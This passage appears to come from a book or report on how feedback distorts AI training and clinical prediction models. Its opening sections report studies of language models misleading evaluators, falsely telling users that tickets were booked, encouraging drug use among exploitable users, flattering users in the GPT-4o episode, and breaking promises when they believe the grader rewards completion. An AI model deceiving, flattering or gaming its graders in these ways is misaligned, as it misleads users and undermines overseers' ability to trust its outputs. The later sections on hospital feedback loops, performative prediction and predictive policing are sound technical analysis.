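The evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But after training, the model's wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tend to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than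 reinforcement learning in general. A clinician with three minutes to read a long chart is in a similar position to the readers, though she knows her subject better than they knew theirs.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. When a booking system failed, the chatbot learned to tell users, who couldn't see the error, that it had booked their ticket. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users. It identified these users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

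The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the total. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped making false claims about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such behaviour but doesn't measure how often it would with real people. Hospitals should still keep the rater's identity out of the model's input, because a model with that information could learn which doctors approve answers without checking them.

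Real users can also reward harmful responses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a case from chat logs in which a user praised a chatbot for responses that broke its safety rules.

The best-known failure in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but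 users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, but its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a more recent account from a production team, reports that a model predicting thumbs-up ratings agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model in a small study, but was unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning for three reasons. Users seldom approved a clarifying question and saved their approval for the final answer, so the ratings favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the ratings favoured flattery. And because approval rates varied by topic, a reward model could predict ratings well by recognising the topic instead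 of judging the answer. The bias against clarifying questions would be especially harmful in medicine, where the best response to an incomplete question is often to ask for the missing information, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

The team kept the predicted ratings as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. This limits the damage but doesn't remove the bias, since Shapira and colleagues show that picking the best of several answers also amplifies it. If the model in the pregnancy example wrote four answers and those agreeing with the doctor always scored higher, the top answer would agree 59% of the time.

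Newer work also examines whether a model only picks up habits that score well or acts on what it believes the scorer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second pattern reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

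The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's influence grew during training. These results concern an automated grader and a model without safety training, and they do not show that a released model would treat doctors the same way. If one did, high ratings on the answers that doctors review would be weak evidence about the answers that nobody reviews. The finding does not apply to an ordinary risk score, which has no beliefs about its grader.

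### Better ways to use ratings

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from a simulated customer. The customer rated one version's advice immediately, but rated the other's only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution they needed. The chatbot's claims did not affect this outcome, so a false promise could not improve it.

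They then tested both versions on 200 people. Immediate ratings were almost the same: 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the other. A hospital that compared the two versions by their immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

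Delayed rating suits hospitals in that many outcomes are known within days. But a patient may die after good advice or recover after bad advice, whereas a television either has the right resolution or doesn't. Knowing the outcome can bias a reviewer, so it is safer to have her first rate the advice on what the doctor knew at the time, then show her the outcome and record any change in her rating. Simulated outcomes are even harder to apply to medicine, because they require predicting how the patient would fare under each treatment. Even the shopping study had a selective labels problem, since people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating.

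A second remedy is to replace the overall rating with an expert rubric, a list of things that a good answer must contain or avoid. A rubric for drug advice might require that the answer check kidney function, give the right dose and cite a source that exists. Software can check the last item, which would have caught the invented citations that the Israeli physicians' ratings missed. But a wrong answer can easily satisfy a short rubric. The programming reward in the experiment by Wen and colleagues was in effect a rubric with two easy items, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. Rewarding only programs that passed the full set of tests worked much better. A clinical rubric therefore needs to cover the difficult and dangerous errors, and experts should revise it when they find wrong answers that satisfy every item. It should also give credit for asking a necessary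 question and for correcting the user.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are most biased towards agreement when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistake in the question themselves. They did not test this, but it takes little effort to have a different clinician apply the rubric.

It is safest to use ordinary ratings only to choose which cases experts review, and to train only on the experts' conclusions. According to OpenAI's account, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that feedback contains information an automated judge would miss. Suppose users approve 900 answers, of which 45 are wrong, and reject 100, of which 40 are wrong. Experts would find errors in two out of five rejected answers, versus one in twenty approved ones. But reviewing only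 the rejected answers would miss more than half of all the errors, including every one that convinced users. The hospital should therefore also review a random 100 of the approved answers. That sample would contain only about five errors, but each would represent nine among all the approved answers.

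## Feedback loops in which errors confirm themselves

A hospital could ignore ratings and overrides and train its alarm only on patient outcomes, but the alarm affects those outcomes too. Suppose the alarm flags a patient who was not going to deteriorate, a nurse accepts the alert, and a doctor moves the patient to intensive care as a precaution. If the hospital's label counts every transfer to intensive care as deterioration, the alert looks correct in the records, and the next version of the alarm learns that similar patients are at high risk.

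In the invented hospital, staff accept 184 of the 920 false alerts in a year. If all 184 lead to precautionary transfers, the alarm appears to improve on every measure:

| | True | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorated | 800 | 984 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 38% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 8% |

The alarm is as good as before. If developers retrain it on these records, it will learn an average risk of almost 10% instead of 8%, so its scores will rise and more healthy patients will pass the threshold. Some of them will go to intensive care too, and the version after that will learn from their transfers.

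The mistake here is in the label, and the hospital could largely avoid it by counting a transfer only if the patient then needed treatment that the ward couldn't give. A better label doesn't help when the prediction causes the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. For a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts 9%, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. The same happens to similar patients, and after retraining on the new records the model predicts 0%. The records are accurate, since the patients did die, but they can't show how many would have lived with ECMO. If the technology improves, the hospital won't find out that it could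 now save some patients like these.

Lenders can create the same problem through interest rates. A bank that overestimates an applicant's risk charges a higher rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the bank example to introduce a general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about, and they describe retraining on the results as repeated risk minimisation:

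$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the adjustable numbers in version $t$ of the model, $D(\theta_t)$ for the cases that arise while that version is in use, and $\ell$ for the penalty for a wrong prediction. Developers fit each version to data that the previous version helped to produce. A version is stable if refitting gives the same version.

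Suppose a group of patients has an 8% risk of deteriorating, and each percentage point of their risk score adds 0.3 points to the recorded rate through precautionary transfers. The first version of the model, trained on records from before the alarm, scores them at 8%. The recorded rate becomes 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.4%, so the second version scores them at 10.4%. The third scores them at 11.1%, and later versions settle at 11.4%. If $r$ is the risk without the alarm and $b$ is the strength of the feedback (0.3 here), the score settles at $r/(1-b)$, provided $b$ is below 1. For these patients, it would settle at 16% if $b$ were 0.5 and at 80% if $b$ were 0.9. If $b$ is 1 or more, the score rises with every update until it reaches its maximum.

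Perdomo and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model changes a little, $\gamma$ how sharply the penalty rises on either side of the best fit, and $\beta$ how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the fit. Each update multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is 0.3 in the example. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantees to common penalties, such as log-loss, that don't always have the sharp minimum this theorem needs.

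The theorem requires a small change in the model to have only a small effect on the data, and cut-offs can break this requirement. In the ECMO example, the whole group loses the treatment when its predicted survival falls from 11% to 9%.

### Stable models that are wrong

A stable model can look faultless. Patients with a score of 11.4% have a recorded deterioration rate of 11.4%, so the score is perfectly calibrated on every new batch of data, even though their risk without the alarm is 8%. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

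The ranking of patients can be wrong too. If doctors transfer one group more readily than another, so that $b$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the groups' scores will settle at 16% and 9% even though both have the same 8% risk. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation of this kind, in which a system's decisions made people's outcomes more extreme. The model was unbiased at first, but after about 10,000 steps of retraining its errors settled at roughly +0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

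Another model may also predict better once in use. Perdomo and colleagues show that under suitable conditions every stable model is close to the best one, and the weaker the feedback, the closer it is. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error. The case is artificial, but it meets all the conditions of the convergence theorem, so convergence alone is not evidence that a model is good.

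Minimizing prediction error would be the wrong goal for a hospital. If a model gives the transplant patients a 0% chance of survival, and they are denied ECMO and die as a result, the model has made no errors. A model that got them treated would make some errors, because some patients would live and others would die. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which is fitting the data as they are, and steering, which is changing the data so that they become easier to predict. Developers who judge a deployed model only by its accuracy can't tell which of the two it is doing.

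*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that the true risk can be worked out from two updates if the feedback is as simple as in the alarm example. There the score rose by 2.4 points at the first update and 0.72 at the second. Dividing the second rise by the first gives $b$ = 0.3, and 10.4 − 0.3 × 8 gives back the original 8%. Hardt also proves that shrinking the predictions at every update (regularisation) makes retraining settle however strong this kind of feedback is. The shrunken scores end up proportional to the true risks, so they rank patients correctly but may be too high or too low.

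Both results could easily fail in a hospital. If doctors react more strongly to alerts for some patients than for others, the final scores are no longer proportional to the risks. If patients or staff habits change between versions, two updates no longer determine $b$.

### Simulations with intensive care records

The most detailed evidence on how quickly such a loop could ruin a clinical model comes from two simulation studies by a team in Toronto. The first, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), used records of about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers trained models to predict death and assumed that doctors would switch a patient to palliative care when the model predicted death.

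Their rule for changing labels follows from this. If the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the label to "died", as if the patient had gone without treatment. They left all other labels unchanged, because a patient who died despite treatment would still have died if the model had wrongly predicted survival. They then updated the model on the altered labels and repeated the process with the next batch of patients.

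After each update, the researchers reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 20%, as a careful hospital might. This failed because they had to choose the threshold using the altered records, where many false positives now counted as correct. On test cases with the original labels, the false positive rate of a logistic regression kept rising while its AUC stayed steady. The scores of healthy patients had risen, but the order of the patients, which is all the AUC measures, had hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

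The problem does sometimes show up in the AUC. In a separate run with random forests, a model updated regularly on unaltered labels clearly beat one left as it was in 1997. With the feedback loop, the old model beat the updated one.

These are simulations, and the main ones assume that doctors follow every prediction. Adam and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case analysis. With a 20% false positive rate and 10% mortality, the rule adds 18 false deaths per 100 patients to the 10 real ones. No hospital would overlook that, so a real loop would probably be slower and harder to spot.

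The update method had a large effect on how fast the false positive rate rose. The rate rose fastest when each update made a single small adjustment to the model using the newest batch, and refitting the model on only the past year of data was also among the worst options. The rate rose most slowly when every update used all the data so far, including the original training set, whose labels the model had never influenced.

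This conflicts with advice about drift. Earlier work on the same hospital's records had favoured refitting on the past year, and Subasri and colleagues got their best results from the previous 60 days. Recent data are better when medicine has changed, but if the model has corrupted the new labels, it is better to use older data. A hospital may well face both problems at once, and would then need some recent labels that the model could not have influenced.

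The false positive rate also rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time (between 50% and 90%). Staff at the invented hospital accept only 20% of false alerts, so its feedback loop should be weaker still. Letting the doctors' trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose protected one type of model (XGBoost) but not another (random forest). Trust depended on the false positive rate on the original training data. The random forest's rate on that data fell as its threshold rose, so the doctors came to trust the model even as it was getting worse.

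### Choices that slow the loop

The second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), looked at what developers can control. It used the Boston records and public datasets on income and credit risk, and again assumed full adoption in most runs.

The threshold had the most direct effect, because the false labels came from false positives. Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. On the Boston records, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19, while a threshold with a slightly lower F1 had a rate of 0.09. After 2002, models with the second threshold had a better AUC on average, and the largest model eventually had a better F1 too. The researchers suggest agreeing with clinicians on the lowest acceptable performance, then choosing the threshold that meets it with the fewest false positives. The alarm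 would miss more patients from the first day, but the model would last longer.

Model size made no clear difference at an initial false positive rate of 0.1, but at 0.2 a logistic regression deteriorated much less than neural networks with several layers. The largest network performed better when labels were clean and data plentiful, but it was flexible enough to learn the false labels. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a network from fitting noise, substantially reduced the damage.

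Many small updates to the model did no more harm than a few large ones as long as developers kept all the old data. When they used a sliding window that discarded older cases, frequent updates were significantly worse.

One result supports having people check alerts as well as raising the threshold. A model with a false positive rate of 0.2 deteriorated considerably less when simulated doctors kept half of its errors out of the labels than a model with a rate of 0.1 whose errors all entered the labels. Both produced about the same number of false labels at the first update. The first model did better because the doctors caught errors at random, including extreme ones, whereas a higher threshold removes only borderline errors. Real doctors may be less likely to question a very confident prediction, so the advantage could be smaller in practice.

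Both studies also tested ways of cleaning the new data before an update:

| Remedy | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out every new case that the model flagged | Best in both studies | Discards the correct alerts too |
| If positive labels have become more common, leave out that many at random | Nearly as good (2020 only) | Assumes the true rate hasn't changed |
| Give less weight to cases that worsen results on clean data | Second best on the Boston records (2022 only) | Slows learning if there is no loop |
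| Adjust the fit for the model's known false positive rate | Third best on the Boston records, weaker on income (2022 only) | Requires an accurate estimate of that rate |
| Leave out the flagged cases with the lowest scores | Some benefit in 2022, worse than random removal in 2020 | Assumes the scores are calibrated |

Surprisingly, the crudest remedy, leaving out flagged cases, did best, but there is reason to be careful with it. It improved the AUC on the Boston records even when there was no feedback loop, so its success may be partly due to that dataset. At the invented hospital, it would remove all 1,480 flagged patients and leave 8,520, of whom 240 are true cases. A model trained only on those patients would learn an average risk of 2.8% instead of 8%, and the only true cases it learned from would be those the previous model missed.

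More sophisticated methods look for individual false labels, for example by checking whether removing a case improves the model. On the credit data, none of them did better than chance, probably because the false labels agree with the model and so don't stand out the way random mistakes do.

The loop is hard to catch early for a similar reason. Adam and colleagues proposed in 2020 to test whether sensitivity has jumped since deployment, as it does in the invented hospital, from 70% to 76%. In their simulations, the test needed between 20 and 440 new cases. But when the first model was trained on 100 cases, its false positive rate had risen from 20% to 46% by the time the test raised the alarm. A genuine improvement would also trigger the test, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate. A silent trial can't reveal the loop at all, because staff don't see the model's outputs and so can't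 act on them.

Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis as evidence of a feedback loop in real use. It found that price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified errors in the housing market, particularly by inflating prices when the estimates were too high.

### Better predictions and worse care

A model can cause harm that its accuracy hides, even if nobody retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, so patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,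 so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who benefited.

In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everybody gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow-growing group and 50% of the fast-growing group survive six months. After the change, survival stays at 70% in the slow-growing group but falls to 30% in the fast-growing group, so overall survival drops from 60% to 50%. The model's AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the wider gap between the groups makes survival easier to predict.

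A higher AUC after deployment can mean benefit or harm, depending on what the hospital did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. In the radiotherapy example, a rise means harm. If the hospital had treated nobody before and now treated the patients with the best outlook, a rise would mean benefit. If an alarm prompted a new treatment for high-risk patients, a rise would mean the treatment made them worse, while a fall could mean it was preventing harm.

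Good calibration isn't reassuring either. In the same simple case, if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Staff either treat patients as they did before or have changed treatment only for those on whom it has no effect.

The proofs don't cover models with many features or hospitals where treatment already varied between patients, so a real alarm's AUC shouldn't be used in this way to judge whether the alarm succeeded. The example still shows that a high AUC after deployment doesn't establish that a model is safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would judge a model by patient outcomes, ideally in a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to it.

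### Where the police look

An error can also confirm itself without changing any outcome, as in predictive policing. Officers find crime where they patrol, so a model that learns from their records and directs their patrols will partly learn where it previously sent them.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of feedback loop with an urn. A city has two areas and one police officer. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to past crime records. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. Ideally, the balls would end up in proportion to the areas' crime rates.

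In an urn model of predictive policing, red and black balls represent two areas. Each draw decides which area to patrol, and if the patrol finds crime, a ball of that area's colour is added. If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value instead of 50%, depending on the starting balls and the luck of the draw. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area should get 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them, because patrols there find slightly more crime, which adds more balls and leads to more patrols.

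Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the second area 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. The error is larger when the areas differ more. For two areas of Oakland, California, the formula gives the busier one 66% of patrols when it should get 61%.

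The remedy is to discard some of the crimes the officer finds. After finding a crime, she draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. Suppose 90% of the balls are red and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. In 100 days, she finds about nine crimes in area A and one in area B. She keeps a tenth of those from A and nine tenths of those from B, or 0.9 from each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. This has the same effect as weighting each record by one over the chance of a patrol, the correction that the hospital used for nurses who didn't reply.

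Ensign and colleagues also tried the remedy on PredPol, a widely used policing model, without changing the model. They ran simulated years in Oakland, using estimates of drug use in place of the true crime rate. The predictions varied wildly between runs and did not approach the right split without the remedy, but fluctuated around it, still noisily, once the remedy was applied.

The correction generously assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents report it at its true rate. In fact, reporting differs by area and by type of crime. The urn also includes only counts, and Adam and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't carry over directly to models that use each patient's features.

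The general idea could still help the alarm where nurses find more illness among flagged patients because they check those patients more closely, provided the hospital also checks random patients at the bedside. But no weighting will correct the ECMO model, because once the hospital refuses ECMO to every transplant patient, it has no treated patients to count.

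## Feedback loops in which prevented harm looks like error

An effective alarm can also corrupt its own training data, because when staff respond to an alert and prevent the harm, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

The size of the distortion depends on how many events the treatment prevents. The table shows a year at the invented hospital if treatment prevents none, a tenth or half of the 560 events the alarm flags.

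| | None prevented | A tenth prevented | Half prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded events among the 1,480 alerted patients | 560 | 504 | 280 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 70% | 68% | 54% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 10% | 11% | 13% |

A warning system looks worse the more harm it prevents. Ellis and colleagues point out that a perfect system would flag only patients whom staff could still save. Staff would then save them, so alerts would be associated with a lower death rate in the records.

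Even when the rate falls only to 19%, well above a 10% threshold, retraining can remove useful alerts because treatment helps some patients more than others. Suppose all alerted patients start with a 38% risk of deterioration. Half have infections, and treatment prevents three quarters of their events. The other half have advanced heart failure, and treatment prevents a quarter of theirs. In the new records, 9.5% of the infection patients and 28.5% of the heart failure patients deteriorate. A refitted model therefore scores the infection patients below the threshold and stops warning about them, although the original model helped them most.

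This loop lowers the recorded risk, but precautionary transfers to intensive care raise it by making false alerts look correct, so the two effects can cancel out. If the alarm prevented 184 events and also prompted 184 needless transfers, the records would still show 560 events among the alerted patients. The alarm's precision would look unchanged, even though 368 patients would have the wrong label.

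### A score for a ward that no longer exists

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain why an ordinary refit goes wrong. Developers fit the first score, $\rho_0$, to records from before the alarm, so it estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the risk of a patient with features $X$ under the old routine. They fit the second score to records from a ward where staff have been acting on the first one, so it estimates

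$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X,\ do(\rho_0)\,],$$

the risk of the same patient when staff see $\rho_0$ and respond to it. The hospital then switches $\rho_0$ off and installs the new score in its place. The new score would be right only if staff could still see the old one.

In one example, a drug makes emergency admission more likely. The first risk score reflects this, and doctors take high-risk patients off the drug. Developers then fit a new score to patients' prescriptions at the time of scoring and their later admissions. The drug looks much safer in these data than it is, because many of the patients listed as taking it stopped after they were scored. If doctors trust the new score, they may leave later patients on the drug.

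Retraining again doesn't necessarily fix this. In the invented hospital, the second version gives no alerts for the infection patients, so they deteriorate 38% of the time again. The third version, trained on those records, starts alerting for them, and the fourth stops. When alerts depend on a threshold, the model can alternate like this indefinitely.

A smoother response can settle down. Suppose staff give more care the higher the score, and each percentage point of the score lowers a patient's risk by $b$ points. If $r$ is the risk without the alarm, then

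$$\rho_{t+1} = r - b\,\rho_t.$$

With $r$ at 38% and $b$ at 0.5, successive versions score the patient at 38%, 19%, 28.5% and 23.75%, eventually settling at $r/(1+b)$, or about 25%. With $b$ at 1, the scores alternate between 38% and 0% indefinitely. Liley and colleagues prove more generally that the scores converge if staff respond gently enough, alternating above and below their limit as they approach it, and that they end up swinging between two values if the response is too strong. The proof assumes that developers use only the latest data and that the effects of treatment wear off before the next round, so keeping old records in the training set should dampen the swings.

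The stable score can also put patients in the wrong order, even though it is accurate for a patient who gets the care that a score of 25% prompts. A patient with a 30% risk that no treatment can lower keeps a score of 30%, and so ranks above the patient scored at 25%, whose 38% risk staff could have reduced. Liley and colleagues show that repeated refitting does not, in general, lead to the score that prevents the most harm for a given amount of care.

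They also construct a case in which developers improve their fitting method, so each new model would predict better if nobody intervened, yet its measured performance gets worse. A hospital that chooses models by measured performance might keep the inferior one.

None of this applies to a score that nobody acts on. Liley and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE II, which surgeons can use only to tell patients their risk. They also discuss keeping the old score in use alongside the new one, so that staff respond first to the old score and then to the risk that remains. The new score stays valid because staff still act on the old one, as they did when developers trained the new one. But each update adds another model for the hospital to run, and in a simplified version of this scheme, the interventions push everybody towards the same level of risk, regardless of cost.

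### Simulated losses in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, tried to measure the damage with records of 130,000 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and a Boston hospital. Their main parameter was the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that lead staff to prevent the outcome. They varied it from 5% to 75% and changed the labels of the patients saved. They also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly rated as safe came to harm because staff gave them less attention. Each model's threshold gave it a sensitivity of 90%.

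In the retraining scenario, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and retrained a model of death in intensive care after each one. Even at the 5% rate, a single retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity (the share of survivors the model does not flag) from 44% to 27%. Across all retrainings, specificity averaged 60% without the model's influence, 48% at the 5% rate and 41% at the 50% rate. Most of the loss came in the first one or two updates. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect when saved patients are counted as healthy.

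The loss at the 5% rate is surprisingly large, and the neglect assumption may be responsible for much of it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them. Staff save 5% of those 90, or four or five people. The model also correctly leaves about 400 survivors unflagged, and 1% of those, or four, die of neglect. The extra deaths are about as numerous as the prevented ones, and they occur among patients the model rated as safe, where a wrong label lowers the AUC most. Real neglect could be higher or lower than 1%, but the result reflects deaths from neglect as well as prevented deaths.

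A model can also distort the data used to train another model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that uses a model to predict acute kidney injury and later builds another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If using the first model prevented 5% of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 18 of these deaths disappeared from the records. If it prevented 50%, 185 disappeared. At the 50% rate, the second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%. The damage could be greater in a real hospital, because sepsis and pneumonia also lead to death, and a model for each would remove more deaths from the records.

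This loop doesn't affect a diagnostic model's own labels, but if staff use the model to decide whom to treat first, it can still affect later models of patient outcomes.

In their last scenario, both models ran at once. When staff acted on one model's prediction, Vaid and colleagues counted the other's prediction for that patient as invalid, because it described the patient before treatment. Acting on 10% of correct warnings invalidated 259 of the 23,053 predictions, and acting on 75% invalidated 12,803. The rule is strict, since giving a patient fluids doesn't make every other prediction worthless. But the advice to run all the models again after a change in treatment, before acting on any of them, is sensible.

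### CHARTWatch

The closest real counterpart to the invented alarm is CHARTWatch, which has run on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since autumn 2020. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care, and it pages the doctors and the charge nurse when the risk is high. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 2.6 alerts a day on a ward with about 84 patients. Staff do respond to the alerts. Nurses measured vital signs as often as the protocol requires after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% later.

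Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) describes an evaluation of whether the response saves lives. It compared 4,023 patients admitted after the tool's launch with 9,626 admitted before it. Deaths, excluding patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, a 26% reduction after adjusting for differences between the patients.

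The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical studies, is more cautious. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to none, several of the evaluators invented CHARTWatch and may profit from it, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the study. Deaths also fell in wards without the alarm, by 11% after adjustment. Accounting for that decline leaves a reduction of about 17% for CHARTWatch, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. The alarm probably helps, but the study doesn't prove it.

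The precision of the alerts doesn't show whether they help patients. During the silent trial, 17% of alerted patients died or went to intensive care, compared with 26% in live use. Other things being equal, the share should have fallen if alerts had prevented many of these events. When Pou-Prom and colleagues also counted moves to palliative care and to a unit for sicker patients on the same ward, the share fell from 31% to 27%. Prevented events, transfers prompted by alerts and the first wave of COVID-19, which overlapped with the silent trial, could all have affected these figures, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

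The most direct evidence on the loop comes from a research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive CHARTWatch alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Alerts that staff expected probably change little, and staff may ignore those they dispute, so most of the prevented harm presumably comes from the 30 they agreed with.

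To test whether retraining CHARTWatch would be safe, the team simulated it with alerts that saved 10%, 30% or 50% of correctly flagged patients. The 10% setting was closest to what they had observed. They estimated that each retraining would reduce AUC by less than 2%, but the losses would accumulate. If each retraining reduced AUC by 2%, five would lower it from 0.76 to 0.69.

A rough check against the mortality figures gives a similar rate of prevention. A drop of half a percentage point in mortality among 4,023 patients is about 20 fewer deaths. During the same period, 482 patients reached high risk, and at a precision of 26% about 125 of them would have died or gone to intensive care. If the alarm prevented all 20 deaths, it prevented about one in seven of the events it flagged. The true share is probably lower, because deaths also declined on the other wards, and some of the patients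 who were saved will have gone to intensive care, which still counts as an event.

So for an alarm like CHARTWatch, retraining once on ordinary records is a modest risk, much smaller than the simulations by Vaid and colleagues suggest. Retraining every year is riskier. The poster only outlines its methods, and an average loss in AUC could hide a large loss for one group, like the infection patients above.

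### Repairing the records

There is no standard remedy. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) lists biased outcomes after deployment among the problems for which hospitals lack guidance. Colacci and colleagues tried leaving out every patient who had an alert but no event, since the alert might have prevented one. They found that this may reduce the damage, at least as measured by AUC.

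This rule creates its own bias, though. If the invented alarm prevents half of the events it flags, the rule keeps 280 of the 1,480 alerted patients, and all 280 deteriorated. The new model's training data would include no patients above the old threshold who stayed well, so the model would learn that patients above that threshold are almost certain to deteriorate. It also couldn't learn from the 920 real false alarms. The model may still rank patients correctly, but its risk scores would be wrong, so the hospital would have to recalibrate them on data that the alarm hasn't influenced.

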